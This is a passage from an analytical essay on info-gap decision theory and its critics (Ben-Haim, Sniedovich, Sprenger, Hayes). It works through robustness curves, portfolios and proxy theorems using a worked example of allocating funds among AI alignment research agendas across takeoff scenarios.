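| 6 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |

With a requirement of 3.5, interpretability ranks first, although oversight has the higher expected value. Oversight does worst in S3, but it would still meet the requirement if the probability of S3 were 63 percent instead of 20, and interpretability would still meet it at 83 percent. AI-run research does well only in S3, so it misses the requirement if the probability of S3 drops below 12.5 percent. Its payoff can never fall far below its estimate of 3.8, but that estimate is barely above the requirement.

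As Ben-Haim stresses, robustness measures how wrong the analyst could be without missing the requirement, not how wrong the analyst actually is. A robustness of 0.78 is therefore not a 78 percent chance of success, and to judge whether it is enough, the planner needs some idea of how large the errors are. For comparison, the two ways of being neutral about takeoff speed gave S3 probabilities of 11 and 56 percent. Oversight and interpretability meet the requirement of 3.5 under both, but AI-run research meets it only under the second.

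### Robustness curves

When robustness is plotted against the requirement, each option's curve slopes down because a more demanding requirement leaves less room for error. The curve reaches zero where the requirement equals the option's estimated payoff. In *Model Validation and Uncertainty Quantification, Volume 3*, Ben-Haim and Cogan call these properties trade-off and zeroing, and describe them as common to all info-gap robustness functions.

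In the example, zeroing means that if the planner requires the full 6.4 points that oversight is estimated to remove, oversight falls short when even a little probability belongs to S3 instead of S1. Ben-Haim concludes that predicted outcomes are a poor basis for choosing between designs when the models may be seriously wrong.

However, zeroing alone is weak evidence against maximising expected value. It applies to oversight, interpretability and AI-run research alike, so it gives no reason to prefer one over another. Someone who maximises expected value also assumes only that the payoff will average 6.4 as errors in both directions cancel out, not that it will be at least 6.4. The slopes of the curves are more informative because they show how quickly each option's payoff falls as the errors grow.

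Each tenth of probability in the wrong place can lower oversight's score by up to 0.54 points and interpretability's by up to 0.23. Oversight has the better estimate at α = 0, but it loses this advantage as α grows. The two robustness curves cross at a requirement of 4.48, where both agendas have a robustness of about 0.35. A planner should choose interpretability if they require less than 4.48 points and oversight if they require more.

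Ben-Haim proves a general condition for such crossings in models where the worst outcome changes in proportion to the horizon of uncertainty. The curves of two options cross at a positive robustness if and only if the option with the better estimated outcome is also more sensitive to error. Otherwise, that option is more robust at every requirement it can meet, and a robust satisficer makes the same choice as an expected-value maximiser.

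*Innovation Dilemmas, Design Optimization, and Info-Gaps* (Ben-Haim, 2016) gives an engineering example of the same pattern. A hole drilled in a loaded plate concentrates stress at its edge, and the designer must decide whether to polish it. The unpolished hole should be a perfect circle with a stress factor of 2.0, but drilling may leave small blemishes that raise the stress sharply. Polishing removes the blemishes but leaves the hole slightly out of round, with an estimated factor of 2.9. A lower factor is better, so the unpolished hole has the better estimate. The robustness curves for the two options cross at a stress factor of 3.3. Polishing is more robust if the plate can bear a factor above that. Otherwise, the designer should leave the hole unpolished.

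Ben-Haim calls this kind of choice an innovation dilemma, because a promising new method is often less well understood than the standard one. *Policy Dilemma of Innovation* (Ben-Haim, Osteen and Moffitt, 2013) extends the idea to public policy. In the alignment example, however, oversight is the riskier choice only because its payoff depends so heavily on S1, not because it is newer.

### Favourable errors

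Estimates can also be too pessimistic. Ben-Haim's opportuneness function measures how wrong the estimate must be before an unusually good result becomes possible. For a hoped-for payoff r_w, well above the requirement, it is

β̂(q, r_w) = the smallest α for which R(q, u) ≥ r_w for some u in U(α).

A small value is better, because a small surprise would then be enough to reach the hoped-for payoff. In the example, the formula becomes (r_w − E) / (b − E), where b is the agenda's best payoff. For a hoped-for payoff of 8, oversight scores 0.44 and interpretability 0.73. AI-run research can never reach 8, so its score is infinite.

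A planner who requires 3.5 and hopes for 8 therefore gets conflicting advice, since interpretability is more robust and oversight more opportune. Ben-Haim shows that the conflict can be unavoidable. In one of his investment problems, all the assets have the same estimated return and differ only in how uncertain that return is. Any change to the portfolio that protects it better against bad surprises also makes it less able to benefit from good ones. The theory has no rule for weighing robustness against opportuneness, so the planner has to decide which matters more.

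### From single agendas to portfolios

Ranking single agendas leaves out the benefit of combining them. Oversight does badly in S3 and AI-run research does well there, so the value of a portfolio with both depends less on the probability of S3 than the value of either agenda alone.

With the right shares, a portfolio removes the same number of points in every scenario. Let a, b and c be the shares of oversight, interpretability and AI-run research. The portfolio removes 10a + 4b + 3c points in S1, 4a + 9b + 3c in S2, and a + 3b + 7c in S3. These are equal when 6a = 5b and 4c = 9a + b. Since the shares must add up to one, a is about 21 percent, b 25 percent and c 54 percent. This portfolio removes about 4.73 points in every scenario, so it meets any requirement up to that amount whatever the probabilities.

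No other portfolio guarantees more. Under the probabilities given in the discussion of Wald's theorem (about 0.34, 0.23 and 0.43), every full division of the budget has an expected value of 4.73, so none can exceed 4.73 in all three scenarios.

AI-run research gets more than half the money even though it has the lowest expected value, because nothing else does well in S3. If the original probabilities are right, this protection lowers expected risk reduction by 1.67 points, about a quarter of what oversight alone would achieve.

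The 21/25/54 portfolio always removes 4.73 points, so its robustness drops from 1 to zero when the requirement exceeds 4.73. For requirements between 4.73 and about 4.77, the most robust portfolio gives 57 percent to oversight and 43 percent to AI-run research. It removes 7 points in S1 and 3.57 in both S2 and S3, with an expected value of 5.29. Above about 4.77, spending everything on oversight is most robust.

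| Portfolio (A/B/C) | Expected value | Worst payoff | Robustness at 4.70 | at 4.75 | at 5.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21/25/54 | 4.73 | 4.73 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 57/0/43 | 5.29 | 3.57 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| 100/0/0 | 6.40 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.26 |

At lower requirements, many portfolios have a robustness of 1, so robustness can no longer rank them. With a requirement of 3.5, the planner could break the tie by choosing the portfolio with the highest expected value among those that never fall below 3.5. That portfolio gives about 58 percent to oversight, 42 percent to AI-run research, and nothing to interpretability, and its expected value is 5.32. Interpretability is the most robust single agenda at this requirement, with an expected value of 5.3. A planner who ranked the agendas individually and funded only the top one would therefore get less protection and a slightly lower expected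 value.

These results assume linear payoffs. Under the square-root returns described earlier, the portfolio with the highest expected value, 49/34/17, removes at least 5.35 points in every scenario. It meets a requirement of 3.5 or 5 whatever the probabilities, so the two rules conflict only at higher requirements. At a requirement of 7, equal thirds have a robustness of 0.75, compared with 0.56 for the 49/34/17 portfolio. A large funder that faces diminishing returns may get much of the robustness it wants by maximising expected value.

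### Choosing the requirement

Under expected value, moving ten points of probability from S1 to S2 was enough to make oversight and interpretability tie. Under info-gap robustness, small changes in the requirement can have equally large effects, even when the planner has learned nothing new about AI. Raising the requirement from 4.72 to 4.74 removes all funding from interpretability, and raising it to 4.80 removes all funding from AI-run research.

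The estimated probabilities still matter because the sets are centred on them. If S1 and S2 each have an estimated probability of 0.4, the robustness of interpretability at a requirement of 5 rises from 0.13 to 0.29 and that of oversight falls from 0.26 to 0.17, which reverses their ranking. At a requirement of 3.5, interpretability ranks first under either estimate. A modest requirement can therefore make the choice less sensitive to the probabilities, but the planner has to defend the requirement instead.

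An engineer can often do so, since the strength of the beam or a design specification sets the limit. A central bank may have an acceptable range for inflation. A funder who wants the lowest possible chance of catastrophe has no comparable limit, because removing 4.7 points of risk is almost as good as removing 4.8. A regulator could create a real threshold by, for example, allowing a system to be deployed only below a stated level of risk. Without one, a funder could choose a requirement that favours a preferred agenda as easily as they could choose a probability that does.

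The requirement also depends on the scale of the payoffs, and Taylor and MacAskill differed about fivefold on that scale. If every payoff in the table were a fifth as large, all three agendas would have zero robustness at a requirement of 3.5, and the method could not rank them until the planner lowered the requirement.

Ben-Haim accepts that the ranking changes with the requirement, and says that the theory "does not determine a unique 'rational decision'". He presents robustness as a tool for exploring options, so a planner should look at the whole curve before settling on a requirement. The planner can also start with a level of robustness and read off the payoff each option guarantees at that level. If up to 30 percent of the probability may be misplaced, oversight guarantees 4.78 points and interpretability 4.61. At 50 percent, oversight guarantees 3.7 and interpretability 4.15. The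 planner then has to judge the size of the error instead of the lowest acceptable payoff, which may be easier for someone who has studied how past forecasts went wrong.

A planner may have several requirements at once, such as a minimum reduction in risk and a limit on how much the research speeds up AI capabilities. One of Ben-Haim's methods is to calculate a robustness for each requirement and judge each option by its lowest. A portfolio that is very likely to be useful but has little margin on the capabilities limit would then rank low.

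### Robustness and the probability of success

A funder would have more reason to rank options by info-gap robustness if the more robust option were also more likely to meet the requirement. Ben-Haim proves that it is under certain conditions, in what he calls proxy theorems. One covers cases where the outcome depends on a single uncertain number and either only rises or only falls as that number grows. The more robust option is then at least as likely to meet the requirement, even if nobody knows the probabilities.

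The comparison of oversight with interpretability can meet this condition. Suppose we are unsure only about how much extra probability belongs to S3. Both agendas get worse as that amount grows. Oversight meets a requirement of 3.5 if the amount is at most 0.54, and interpretability meets it if the amount is at most 0.78. Interpretability meets the requirement whenever oversight does, so it must be at least as likely to meet it.

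The result fails when AI-run research is included, because AI-run research pays off more as S3 becomes more likely. If probability can only shift toward S3, AI-run research is certain to meet the requirement, even though its robustness of 0.38 is the lowest of the three. That score reflects the risk that S3 is less likely than the planner thought, which this case rules out.

Ben-Haim's other theorem allows many uncertain quantities but makes the strong assumption that the error in each option's estimated outcome, divided by that option's sensitivity to uncertainty, has the same probability distribution for every option. Investors might check this against past returns, but the published record of alignment research is too thin for a funder to establish that mistakes about interpretability follow the same pattern as mistakes about AI-run research.

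### How the shape of the sets affects diversification

The sets so far cover errors in the probabilities, but a planner can also build sets around the payoffs. The shape of those sets then determines whether the money goes to one agenda or several.

Let q be the list of budget shares and ũ the list of estimated payoffs, one for each agenda. The estimated payoff of the portfolio is q·ũ, the sum of each share times its payoff. If v is the list of errors, the true payoff is q·ũ + q·v. An ellipsoidal set contains every list of errors for which

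vᵀWv ≤ α².

The matrix W sets the shape of the region. With two agendas the region is an ellipse centred on the estimate, and if W is the identity matrix, it is a circle of radius α. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that q·v can be no lower than −α√(qᵀW⁻¹q), and it reaches that value when v points in the direction of −W⁻¹q. The worst payoff is therefore q·ũ − α√(qᵀW⁻¹q). Setting it equal to the requirement gives

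α̂ = (q·ũ − r_c) / √(qᵀW⁻¹q),

or zero if this is negative. Ben-Haim derives the formula for financial investments and sets W to the inverse of the covariance matrix of past returns, which records how much each return varied and how far the returns moved together. The bottom of the fraction is then the portfolio's standard deviation, so robustness counts how many standard deviations the estimated return lies above the requirement.

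*The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (Sniedovich, 2007) uses a small example to argue that info-gap theory is a version of maximin and examines only the neighbourhood of a possibly poor estimate. Two investments have estimated payoffs of 16 and 14, the requirement is 10, and W is the identity matrix. Maximising expected value means putting all the money in the first investment, which gives a robustness of 6. The most robust division is 60/40, which raises robustness to 7.21 but lowers the estimated payoff from 16 to 15.2.

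Each investment's share of the money is proportional to its margin, the amount by which its estimated payoff exceeds the requirement. Here the margins are 6 and 4. Raising the requirement shifts money to the first investment, which gets 53 percent when the requirement is zero and everything when it is 14, because the second investment then has no margin.

The same rule applies to the three agendas if their expected values serve as the estimated payoffs and the matrix is again the identity. With a requirement of 3.5, the margins are 2.9, 1.8 and 0.3, so oversight gets 58 percent of the budget, interpretability 36 percent and AI-run research 6 percent. With a requirement of 5, oversight gets 82 percent and interpretability 18 percent. When the sets covered the probabilities, oversight got the whole budget at a requirement of 5.

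Interval sets give a very different result. Each payoff can now depart from its estimate by up to α times a fixed half-width, whatever happens to the others. If s lists the half-widths, the robustness of a portfolio is

α̂ = (q·ũ − r_c) / (q·s).

This is a weighted average of the robustness of the single agendas, as long as each has an estimate above the requirement. An average cannot exceed its largest member, so with linear payoffs, spreading the money never gives more robustness than funding the most robust agenda alone. With the earlier estimates of 16 and 14, half-widths of 4 and 1, and a requirement of 10, the first agenda has a robustness of 6/4 = 1.5 and the second has 4/1 = 4, so the second gets all the money. The 60/40 division that was best under circular sets has a robustness of only 1.86 here.

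The results differ because the two shapes allow different combinations of errors. Interval sets allow every payoff to be at its worst at the same time, so diversification has no benefit. In a circular set, a large error in one payoff leaves less room for an error in the other, so a portfolio that holds both is safer.

The shape of the uncertainty model also matters when the errors are in the probabilities. In one of Ben-Haim's examples, a manager wants a service's daily capacity to match the number of clients, estimated to average three. On that estimate, a capacity of four is slightly more likely to match exactly than a capacity of one. If the average is uncertain, the two robustness curves cross, but only where the manager would accept a 97 percent chance of a mismatch. If the probability of each number of clients is uncertain separately, the ranking never reverses.

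Applied to the three scenarios, that second kind of set lets each probability rise or fall by at most a fraction α of its own estimate, so at α = 0.5 the probability of S3 can reach at most 30 percent. The robustness curves for oversight and interpretability now cross at 4.32 instead of 4.48. With a requirement of 4.4, the original sets rank interpretability first, with a robustness of 0.39 against 0.37 for oversight, while the new sets rank oversight first, with 0.56 against 0.53 for interpretability. Under the new sets, a scenario with an estimated probability of zero also stays at zero, however large α becomes.

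The shape of the uncertainty sets should therefore reflect how the planner thinks the estimates could fail. If interpretability and oversight would fail for unrelated reasons, something like an ellipsoid makes sense and supports funding both. If a new kind of AI system could make both obsolete at once, the sets should let both payoffs fall together, and splitting money between them protects much less. An alignment funder would have to choose W by judgement, because they have no equivalent of the decades of returns that an investor can use to estimate it.

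## Formal objections to info-gap and the replies

Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, is the most persistent critic of info-gap theory. At the end of 2006 he began campaigning against its spread among ecologists in Australia. His *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory* calls it "voodoo decision theory". The label rests on four separate claims of unequal strength: that info-gap robustness is an old rule under a new name, that engineers already use the same measure for small errors, that the size of the total uncertainty does not affect it, and that it is no better than the estimate it starts from.

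### The maximin proof

Wald's maximin rule, proposed in the 1940s, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is best. Ben-Haim's 2006 book presents info-gap theory as "radically different from all current theories of decision under uncertainty". Sniedovich responded in 2007 by proving that info-gap robustness is a special case of maximin.

The proof treats the decision as a game against nature. The planner chooses an option q and a horizon of uncertainty α together. Nature then chooses the worst value of u within the set U(α). The planner's payoff is

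φ(q, α, u) = α if R(q, u) ≥ r_c, and 0 otherwise.

If U(α) contains any value at which the option misses the requirement, nature will choose it and the planner will get nothing. The planner therefore does best to name the largest α for which U(α) contains no such value. That α is the option's robustness, α̂, so a maximin planner chooses the option with the largest α̂.

For example, suppose the requirement is 3.5 points. A planner who names oversight and 0.5 scores 0.5, because oversight removes at least 3.7 points even if half the probability is misplaced. If the planner names oversight and 0.6 instead, the score is 0, because oversight removes only 3.16 points in the worst case. The highest possible scores are 0.54 with oversight, 0.78 with interpretability and 0.38 with AI-run research. Maximin and robust satisficing therefore both select interpretability.

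The proof is sound, and it refutes the claim that info-gap is radically new. In one reply, Ben-Haim argues that info-gap analysis cannot be a worst-case method, because nobody knows the worst case when the horizon has no limit. But the construction requires a worst value only inside each set U(α), and the definition of α̂ already uses that value. The agenda example even has an overall worst case, in which all the probability falls on the scenario where an agenda does least.

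A better reply, from Ben-Haim (2010), is that the two rules start from different information and can give different advice. Ordinary maximin requires a fixed horizon. Suppose a planner believes that up to half the probability may be misplaced and needs to remove 5 points of risk. At that horizon, interpretability guarantees 4.15 points and oversight 3.7, so ordinary maximin favours interpretability. Both guarantees fall short of 5, however. Oversight guarantees 5 points until the error reaches 0.26, and interpretability only until 0.13, so a robust satisficer chooses oversight.

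That choice is sensible if 5 points is a real threshold, like the load at which a beam breaks. If it is only a target, a guarantee of 4.15 points is better than one of 3.7, and the maximin planner has the stronger case.

Ben-Haim concedes that an observer can always describe a robust satisficer's choice as maximin by assuming a suitable horizon. Someone who saw the planner fund oversight could assume a horizon of 0.2, at which oversight guarantees 5.32 points and interpretability 4.84. But the planner thinks the error could be 0.5, and should not adopt a horizon of 0.2 as a belief because it gives a higher guarantee.

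Sniedovich and Ben-Haim therefore agree on most of the mathematics. Sniedovich counts any problem with the right form as maximin, whatever the payoff stands for, while Ben-Haim reserves the word for planners who compare worst outcomes at a horizon they have fixed. Some users of info-gap theory take a middle position. Wintle and colleagues, quoted in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (Sniedovich, 2011), wrote that info-gap "generalizes the maximin strategy" by finding the worst outcome at one horizon after another.

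Because info-gap and maximin are closely related, algorithms for maximin problems can often compute info-gap robustness too, as Ben-Haim points out. Info-gap also shares maximin's pessimism, since a single bad combination inside the horizon, however far-fetched, is enough to fail an option. Sniedovich complains that writers on info-gap don't warn about this, as writers on worst-case methods regularly do.

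### The radius of stability

Sniedovich (2010), in *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory*, makes the identification more specific by equating info-gap robustness with the radius of stability, the radius of the largest ball around a chosen value within which a system stays stable. If "stable" means "meets the requirement" and the centre of the ball is the estimate, the radius is α̂. The beam that can tolerate an error of 100 newtons per metre has a radius of stability of 100.

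The concept is much older than info-gap theory. Sniedovich (2022), in *Review 2-2022*, quotes numerical analysts who used it in 1962, as well as later work in optimisation and control theory, some of it on how much demand an electrical network can take before it breaks down. He objects that a 2019 chapter by Ben-Haim still does not mention the concept.

This matters for more than credit, because in the uses Sniedovich quotes, the radius measures resistance to small disturbances around a nominal value. The operators of an electrical network know roughly what demand to expect because they supply it every day, but nobody has that kind of knowledge about takeoff.

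Still, the definition does not require the ball to be small. At a requirement of 3.5, interpretability can tolerate having 78 percent of the probability misplaced, which is most of the possible error. Ben-Haim also builds sets of functions and of whole probability distributions, so the uncertainty need not be a small change in one parameter. The older uses do show that the radius has to be accompanied by a record of disturbances to compare it with. A network's operators have such records, but a funder who borrows the measure has few.

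### The invariance theorem

Sniedovich's other theorem concerns the total region of uncertainty, which contains every value the truth could take. If the most robust option has robustness α̂ and the region already contains a set slightly larger than U(α̂), enlarging the region does not change the answer. The planner stops widening the nested sets as soon as the option fails, so values further out do not affect the calculation.

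The beam fails at a load of 200 newtons per metre, and its robustness is 100 whether the greatest conceivable load is 250 or 25,000. Oversight meets a requirement of 3.5 until the probability of S3 (fast takeoff) rises to 63 percent, with the probabilities of S1 and S2 staying in the same ratio. Its robustness is 0.54 both for a planner who thinks the probability of S3 could be as high as 65 percent and for one who thinks it could be as high as 95, although the second has far more to fear. Sniedovich calls the range of possibilities left unexamined a "No Man's Land" and concludes that info-gap theory ignores severe uncertainty instead of dealing with it.

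Ben-Haim replies that an info-gap model is a family of sets that usually grow without limit, so it does not analyze just one small region. This is true of the model but does not answer the theorem, because the calculation never uses any set larger than the first one that contains a failure.

A stronger defence is that no safety margin depends on how large the hazard could be. A house's height above a river is worth knowing even though it doesn't depend on how high the river could rise, but the owner still has to compare it with likely floods to judge whether the house is safe. Ben-Haim leaves the equivalent comparison to the decision maker, and calls "how robust is robust enough?" a value judgement. The answer does depend partly on values, but it also depends on how far the truth may lie from the estimate, which is a question of fact.

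### Moving the estimate

The most serious objection is that info-gap robustness is local. If the estimate is poor, the true value may be far from it, and an option that is safe near the estimate may fail at the true value. Ben-Haim cannot reply that the true value is probably close by, because his sets contain no information about likelihood. Sniedovich argues that if the estimate is good, the uncertainty is not severe, and if it is bad, its neighbourhood is a bad place to test a decision.

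Sniedovich illustrates this with the two investments described earlier. With a requirement of 10 and an estimate of (16, 14), the most robust split is 60/40, with a robustness of 7.21. If the estimate changes to (20, 20), the most robust split is 50/50, with a robustness of 14.14. He asks why anyone facing severe uncertainty should prefer the first answer to the second.

The doubling is less damaging than it looks, because both estimated payoffs have risen further above the requirement and any measure of safety margin should rise with them. A better test is how the old split, chosen under the wrong estimate, performs at the new one. Its robustness there is 13.87, only 2 percent below the best available.

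If the estimate is instead (10, 20), all the money should go to the second investment, which has a robustness of 10, compared with only 5.55 for the 60/40 split. Sniedovich shows that the best share for the first investment rises from 0 to 100 percent as the estimate moves from (10, 20) to (20, 10). Local robustness therefore works well when the planner has misjudged all the options in the same way, but poorly when the planner has misjudged them relative to one another.

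We can apply the same test to the agendas. Suppose we swap the probabilities of fast takeoff and slow takeoff with visible faults, so that the probabilities of S1, S2 and S3 change from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The expected values become 3.7 for oversight, 5.0 for interpretability and 5.0 for AI-run research.

| Robustness at a requirement of 3.5 | Estimate 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.2 | Estimate 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.5 |
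|---|---|---|
| A: oversight | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| B: interpretability | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| C: AI-run research | 0.38 | 0.75 |

Oversight loses nearly all its robustness, AI-run research rises from last place to a tie for first, and interpretability hardly changes. A planner who had chosen interpretability for its robustness would have no reason to regret the choice, but one who had relied on the ranking of the other two agendas would have been badly misled.

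The original analysis contained part of the warning. By the measure used here, the new probabilities lie at a horizon of 0.6 from the old ones, because the probability of S1 fell by 60 percent of its original value. Interpretability was certain to meet the requirement at that horizon because its robustness is 0.78, while oversight, with a robustness of 0.54, had no such guarantee, although it does narrowly meet the requirement with 3.7 points. An option will meet the planner's requirement if the truth lies within its α̂, and this conclusion needs no assumption about likelihood.

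The ecologist Mark Burgman defends info-gap theory on similar grounds. He argues that a manager eventually has to buy the nature reserve or build the fence, and then wants to know how wrong the model behind that decision can be. Sniedovich answers in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2008) that ecologists publish info-gap studies to find robust decisions under severe uncertainty, and that he knows of none that merely checks a decision already made. He may be right about the literature, but the use Burgman describes is still reasonable.

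### Testing the whole region

Sniedovich advises examining the whole region of uncertainty, or a sample large enough to represent it. With three scenarios, a planner can examine the whole region exactly. Every possible set of three probabilities is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty in S1, S2 or S3, and the planner can calculate the share of the triangle in which each agenda meets the requirement.

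| Share of the triangle where the agenda succeeds | Requirement 3.5 | Requirement 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A: oversight | 77% | 46% |
| B: interpretability | 96% | 53% |
| C: AI-run research | 77% | 25% |

At a requirement of 3.5, interpretability comes first again, but oversight no longer beats AI-run research. At a requirement of 5, the two methods produce different winners. Info-gap analysis from the original estimate puts oversight ahead of interpretability, by 0.26 to 0.13, but that lead depends on where the estimate is, and interpretability succeeds in more of the triangle.

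These percentages are not neutral either, because measuring success by area gives every set of probabilities equal weight, and a different description of the same possibilities would give different areas, as happened with the duration and speed of takeoff. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) ask whether robust satisficing owes its appeal to hidden probabilities of this kind. They set info-gap aside and study robust decision making (RDM), in which analysts run options through many simulated futures. They note that RDM's developers took inspiration from Starr's 1966 rule, which selects the option that is best under the largest share of probability assignments and explicitly counts all assignments as equally likely. Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta (1972), in an early treatment of robustness as a criterion for planning, likewise acknowledge that their measure amounts to treating all outcomes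 as equally likely and scoring success as 1 and failure as 0.

So a planner who surveys the whole region, rather than just the neighbourhood of a poor estimate, has to decide how to weight its parts. Looking only at the worst case avoids the need for weights but is more pessimistic.

The estimate matters least where a portfolio can cover every scenario. Giving about 58 percent to oversight and 42 percent to AI-run research removes at least 3.5 points whatever the probabilities are, so the locality objection does not apply to that division. The guarantee still depends on the payoffs in the table and on the list of scenarios being complete.

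### Robustness as a stand-in for probability

Ben-Haim's proxy theorems would answer much of this criticism, because where they apply, a planner can raise the probability of success without knowing it. *Robust satisficing and the probability of survival* (Ben-Haim, 2014) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for this, and *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?* (Ben-Haim, 2011) sets them out at greater length.

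The main theorem covers options whose results depend on a single uncertain number x. Suppose higher values of x are worse, and let k be the highest value at which an option still meets the requirement. The option's chance of success is the probability that x is at most k. Its robustness is the horizon h at which the upper edge of its uncertainty set, x*(h), reaches k. Both the probabilities and the sets may differ between options.

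Under some further conditions of continuity, robustness and the chance of success rank two options in the same order if and only if the sets and the probabilities are what Ben-Haim calls coherent. Coherence means that one of the options, here option 1, satisfies both

P₁(x ≤ k₁) > P₂(x ≤ k₂)

and

k₁ − x₁*(h) > k₂ − x₂*(h),

where the second inequality must hold when h equals the robustness of option 1 and also when it equals the robustness of option 2.

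The first inequality just means that option 1 is more likely to succeed. The second means that option 1 has more room left between the edge of its set and its limit. At the horizon where option 2 has no room left, option 1 still has some, so option 1 is more robust. Coherence therefore nearly restates the conclusion, and the general theorem gives a planner no way to check whether coherence holds.

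The useful results are the special cases in which a planner can recognise coherence without knowing the probabilities. In the simplest case, neither the sets nor the probabilities depend on the option, so both inequalities reduce to k₁ > k₂. This covers the earlier comparison of oversight with interpretability when the only doubt was how much extra probability belonged to S3.

Doubts about payoffs are harder, because the errors can differ between agendas. Suppose the planner estimates a payoff of 6.4 for oversight and 5.3 for interpretability, requires at least 3.5, and allows both estimates the same range of error. Oversight has a margin of 2.9 and interpretability 1.8, so oversight is more robust. But suppose the true payoffs are normally distributed around the estimates, with a standard deviation of 4 points for oversight and 2 for interpretability. Interpretability is then more likely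 to meet the requirement, with a probability of 82 percent compared with 77 percent for oversight.

The planner could repair the ranking by making oversight's range of error twice as wide as interpretability's, which would cut oversight's robustness from 2.9 to 1.45. To do so, the planner would have to know that mistakes about oversight tend to be about twice as large as mistakes about interpretability. The proxy theorems therefore bring back part of the probabilistic assumption that info-gap theory was meant to avoid. The planner need not know the chance of success, or even the shape of the curves, but does need to know how the typical errors of different agendas compare. That is less than an expected-value calculation requires, but it is still a claim about how often errors of various sizes occur.

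Ben-Haim acknowledges that a change which increases robustness need not increase the chance of success, and he cites Lior Davidovitch's finding that a proxy theorem requires "very strict conditions". He also acknowledges that the highest attainable chance of success may be very small.

Ben-Haim appeals to selection to explain how anyone could have coherent sets without knowing the probabilities. An animal that forages by a rule badly matched to its food supply starves, and an investor who misjudges the market goes broke, so the rules that survive tend to suit their surroundings even if nobody understands why. In *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (2012), he cites evidence that info-gap robust strategies are widespread in foraging and in financial markets. This explanation is plausible where there are many rounds and quick feedback, as when animals forage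 every day, but a funder of alignment research will see at most one takeoff.

### Plausibility, units and requirements

*Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory*, a 2013 article by Keith Hayes, Simon Barry, Geoffrey Hosack and Gareth Peters, reviews the theory's use in ecology in a calmer tone. Sniedovich quotes it in an update to *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making*. The article raises four concerns. Two of them, sensitivity to the initial estimate and the local nature of the analysis, are also Sniedovich's complaints, and because the article draws on his proofs, its agreement with him is not fully independent. The other two are that analysts set up the model of error arbitrarily and bring in judgements of plausibility ad hoc.

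An analyst who calculates a robustness of, say, 0.54 must then decide whether so large an error is plausible. Hayes had already warned in a 2011 report, which Sniedovich quotes in *Second Call for The Reassessment of the Use and Promotion of Info-Gap*, that analysts who turn to info-gap because they are reluctant to give probabilities "may be disappointed" to learn that they must say which values are plausible. Hayes and colleagues regard this requirement as incompatible with the theory's core premise, and it does contradict the idea that the horizon of uncertainty is simply unknown. The objection matters less in practice, because a planner may have good grounds for thinking that the probability of S3 is below 60 percent without being able to give odds for every value up to 60.

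The charge of arbitrariness is harder to answer, because the ranking can depend on the unit in which the planner measures error. Suppose the best estimate is that takeoff will last four years. Interpretability meets the requirement if takeoff lasts at least two years, and AI-run research meets it if takeoff lasts no more than seven. Interpretability can therefore tolerate an error of two years and AI-run research an error of three, so AI-run research is more robust. But the planner could instead measure takeoff by its speed, the fraction completed per year. The estimate is then 0.25, interpretability fails above 0.5, and AI-run research fails below about 0.14. Interpretability can tolerate an error of 0.25 and AI-run research only 0.11, so the ranking reverses.

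Each agenda's chance of success is the same in both descriptions, so robustness cannot be a reliable guide to it in both. The problem gets worse when α has to cover different kinds of error at once. A planner who doubts both the probabilities and the payoffs must decide how many points of payoff count as an error equal to ten points of probability. Info-gap theory has no rule for that, so the choice is arbitrary, as it was when the planner used expected value and tried to spread probability evenly over durations or speeds.

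The philosopher Jan Sprenger raised the issue of units in a draft that Sniedovich discusses in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011). Sprenger also warned about systems that respond irregularly. For example, if an agenda works for every takeoff length except those between four and a half and five years, and the estimate is six years, its robustness is one year. Another agenda that fails at every length below four years has a robustness of two years, although it fails in many more cases.

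Ben-Haim responds to the difficulty of choosing a requirement by arguing that decision makers often know what they need better than they know how wrong they could be. A regulator may demand a failure rate below one in a million per year. An owner who talks about making a firm last as long as possible may, on reflection, be content with another 40 years. A stockbroker who promises to maximise clients' wealth needs only to do better than other brokers.

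These examples work because missing the threshold has a consequence, either the regulator refusing approval or the clients leaving. A funder without such a threshold may not know the requirement or the horizon with much confidence. RDM has a similar gap. Its developers define a robust strategy as one with small regret (the shortfall from the best available choice) over many futures, but Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance on how small the regret must be.

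### A sensitivity test around a supported estimate

Sprenger (2012), in *Environmental Risk Analysis*, gives the most balanced verdict. He describes info-gap analysis as a sensitivity analysis around an initial estimate, which depends on the quality of that estimate and is inadequate if the estimate is grossly mistaken. He still considers it an improvement on "naive expected utility maximization", after comparing the two on a decision about the Sumatran rhino. A planner who sees only that oversight scores 6.4 and interpretability 5.3 does not learn that oversight's score falls more than twice as fast as the errors grow. A careful user of expected value would also test for this, so info-gap is an improvement only on careless use of expected value.

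Sprenger also says info-gap suits cases with one reasonable model whose numbers are uncertain. Where several models compete, as in climate science, he recommends relying on conclusions that hold across models with different structures. Takeoff forecasts also involve competing models, which suggests repeating the info-gap test from every estimate that has serious support. If both sets of probabilities in the agenda example qualified, the lower of interpretability's two robustness values at a requirement of 3.5 would be 0.75, compared with 0.38 for AI-run research and 0.07 for oversight.

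Support for an estimate is a matter of degree. Sniedovich accepts that data, experience and familiarity with a problem can justify an estimate, but says that the uncertainty is then no longer severe. Much of AI forecasting lies between his two cases. Estimates of when AI will automate coding rest on measured trends and on several methods that give similar dates, so a funder can learn something by asking how many years of error a portfolio can tolerate. Estimates of how fast takeoff will go, or whether models will hide their aims, have much less support. For those, a funder learns little from knowing that a portfolio is safe near one guess, and has more reason to look for a portfolio that does acceptably in every scenario on the list.

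## Other rules that do without a single set of probabilities

Info-gap analysis starts from one estimate, and the most damaging criticisms of it concern poor estimates. Other rules either need no estimate or replace it with a set of probabilities that the evidence has not ruled out. Given the same payoff table, these rules divide the same budget very differently.

### Equal probabilities

The simplest rule, the Laplace criterion, treats every scenario as equally likely and maximises expected value. With a probability of one third for each scenario, interpretability has an expected value of 5.33, compared with 5 for oversight and 4.33 for AI-run research, so with linear payoffs it gets the whole budget.

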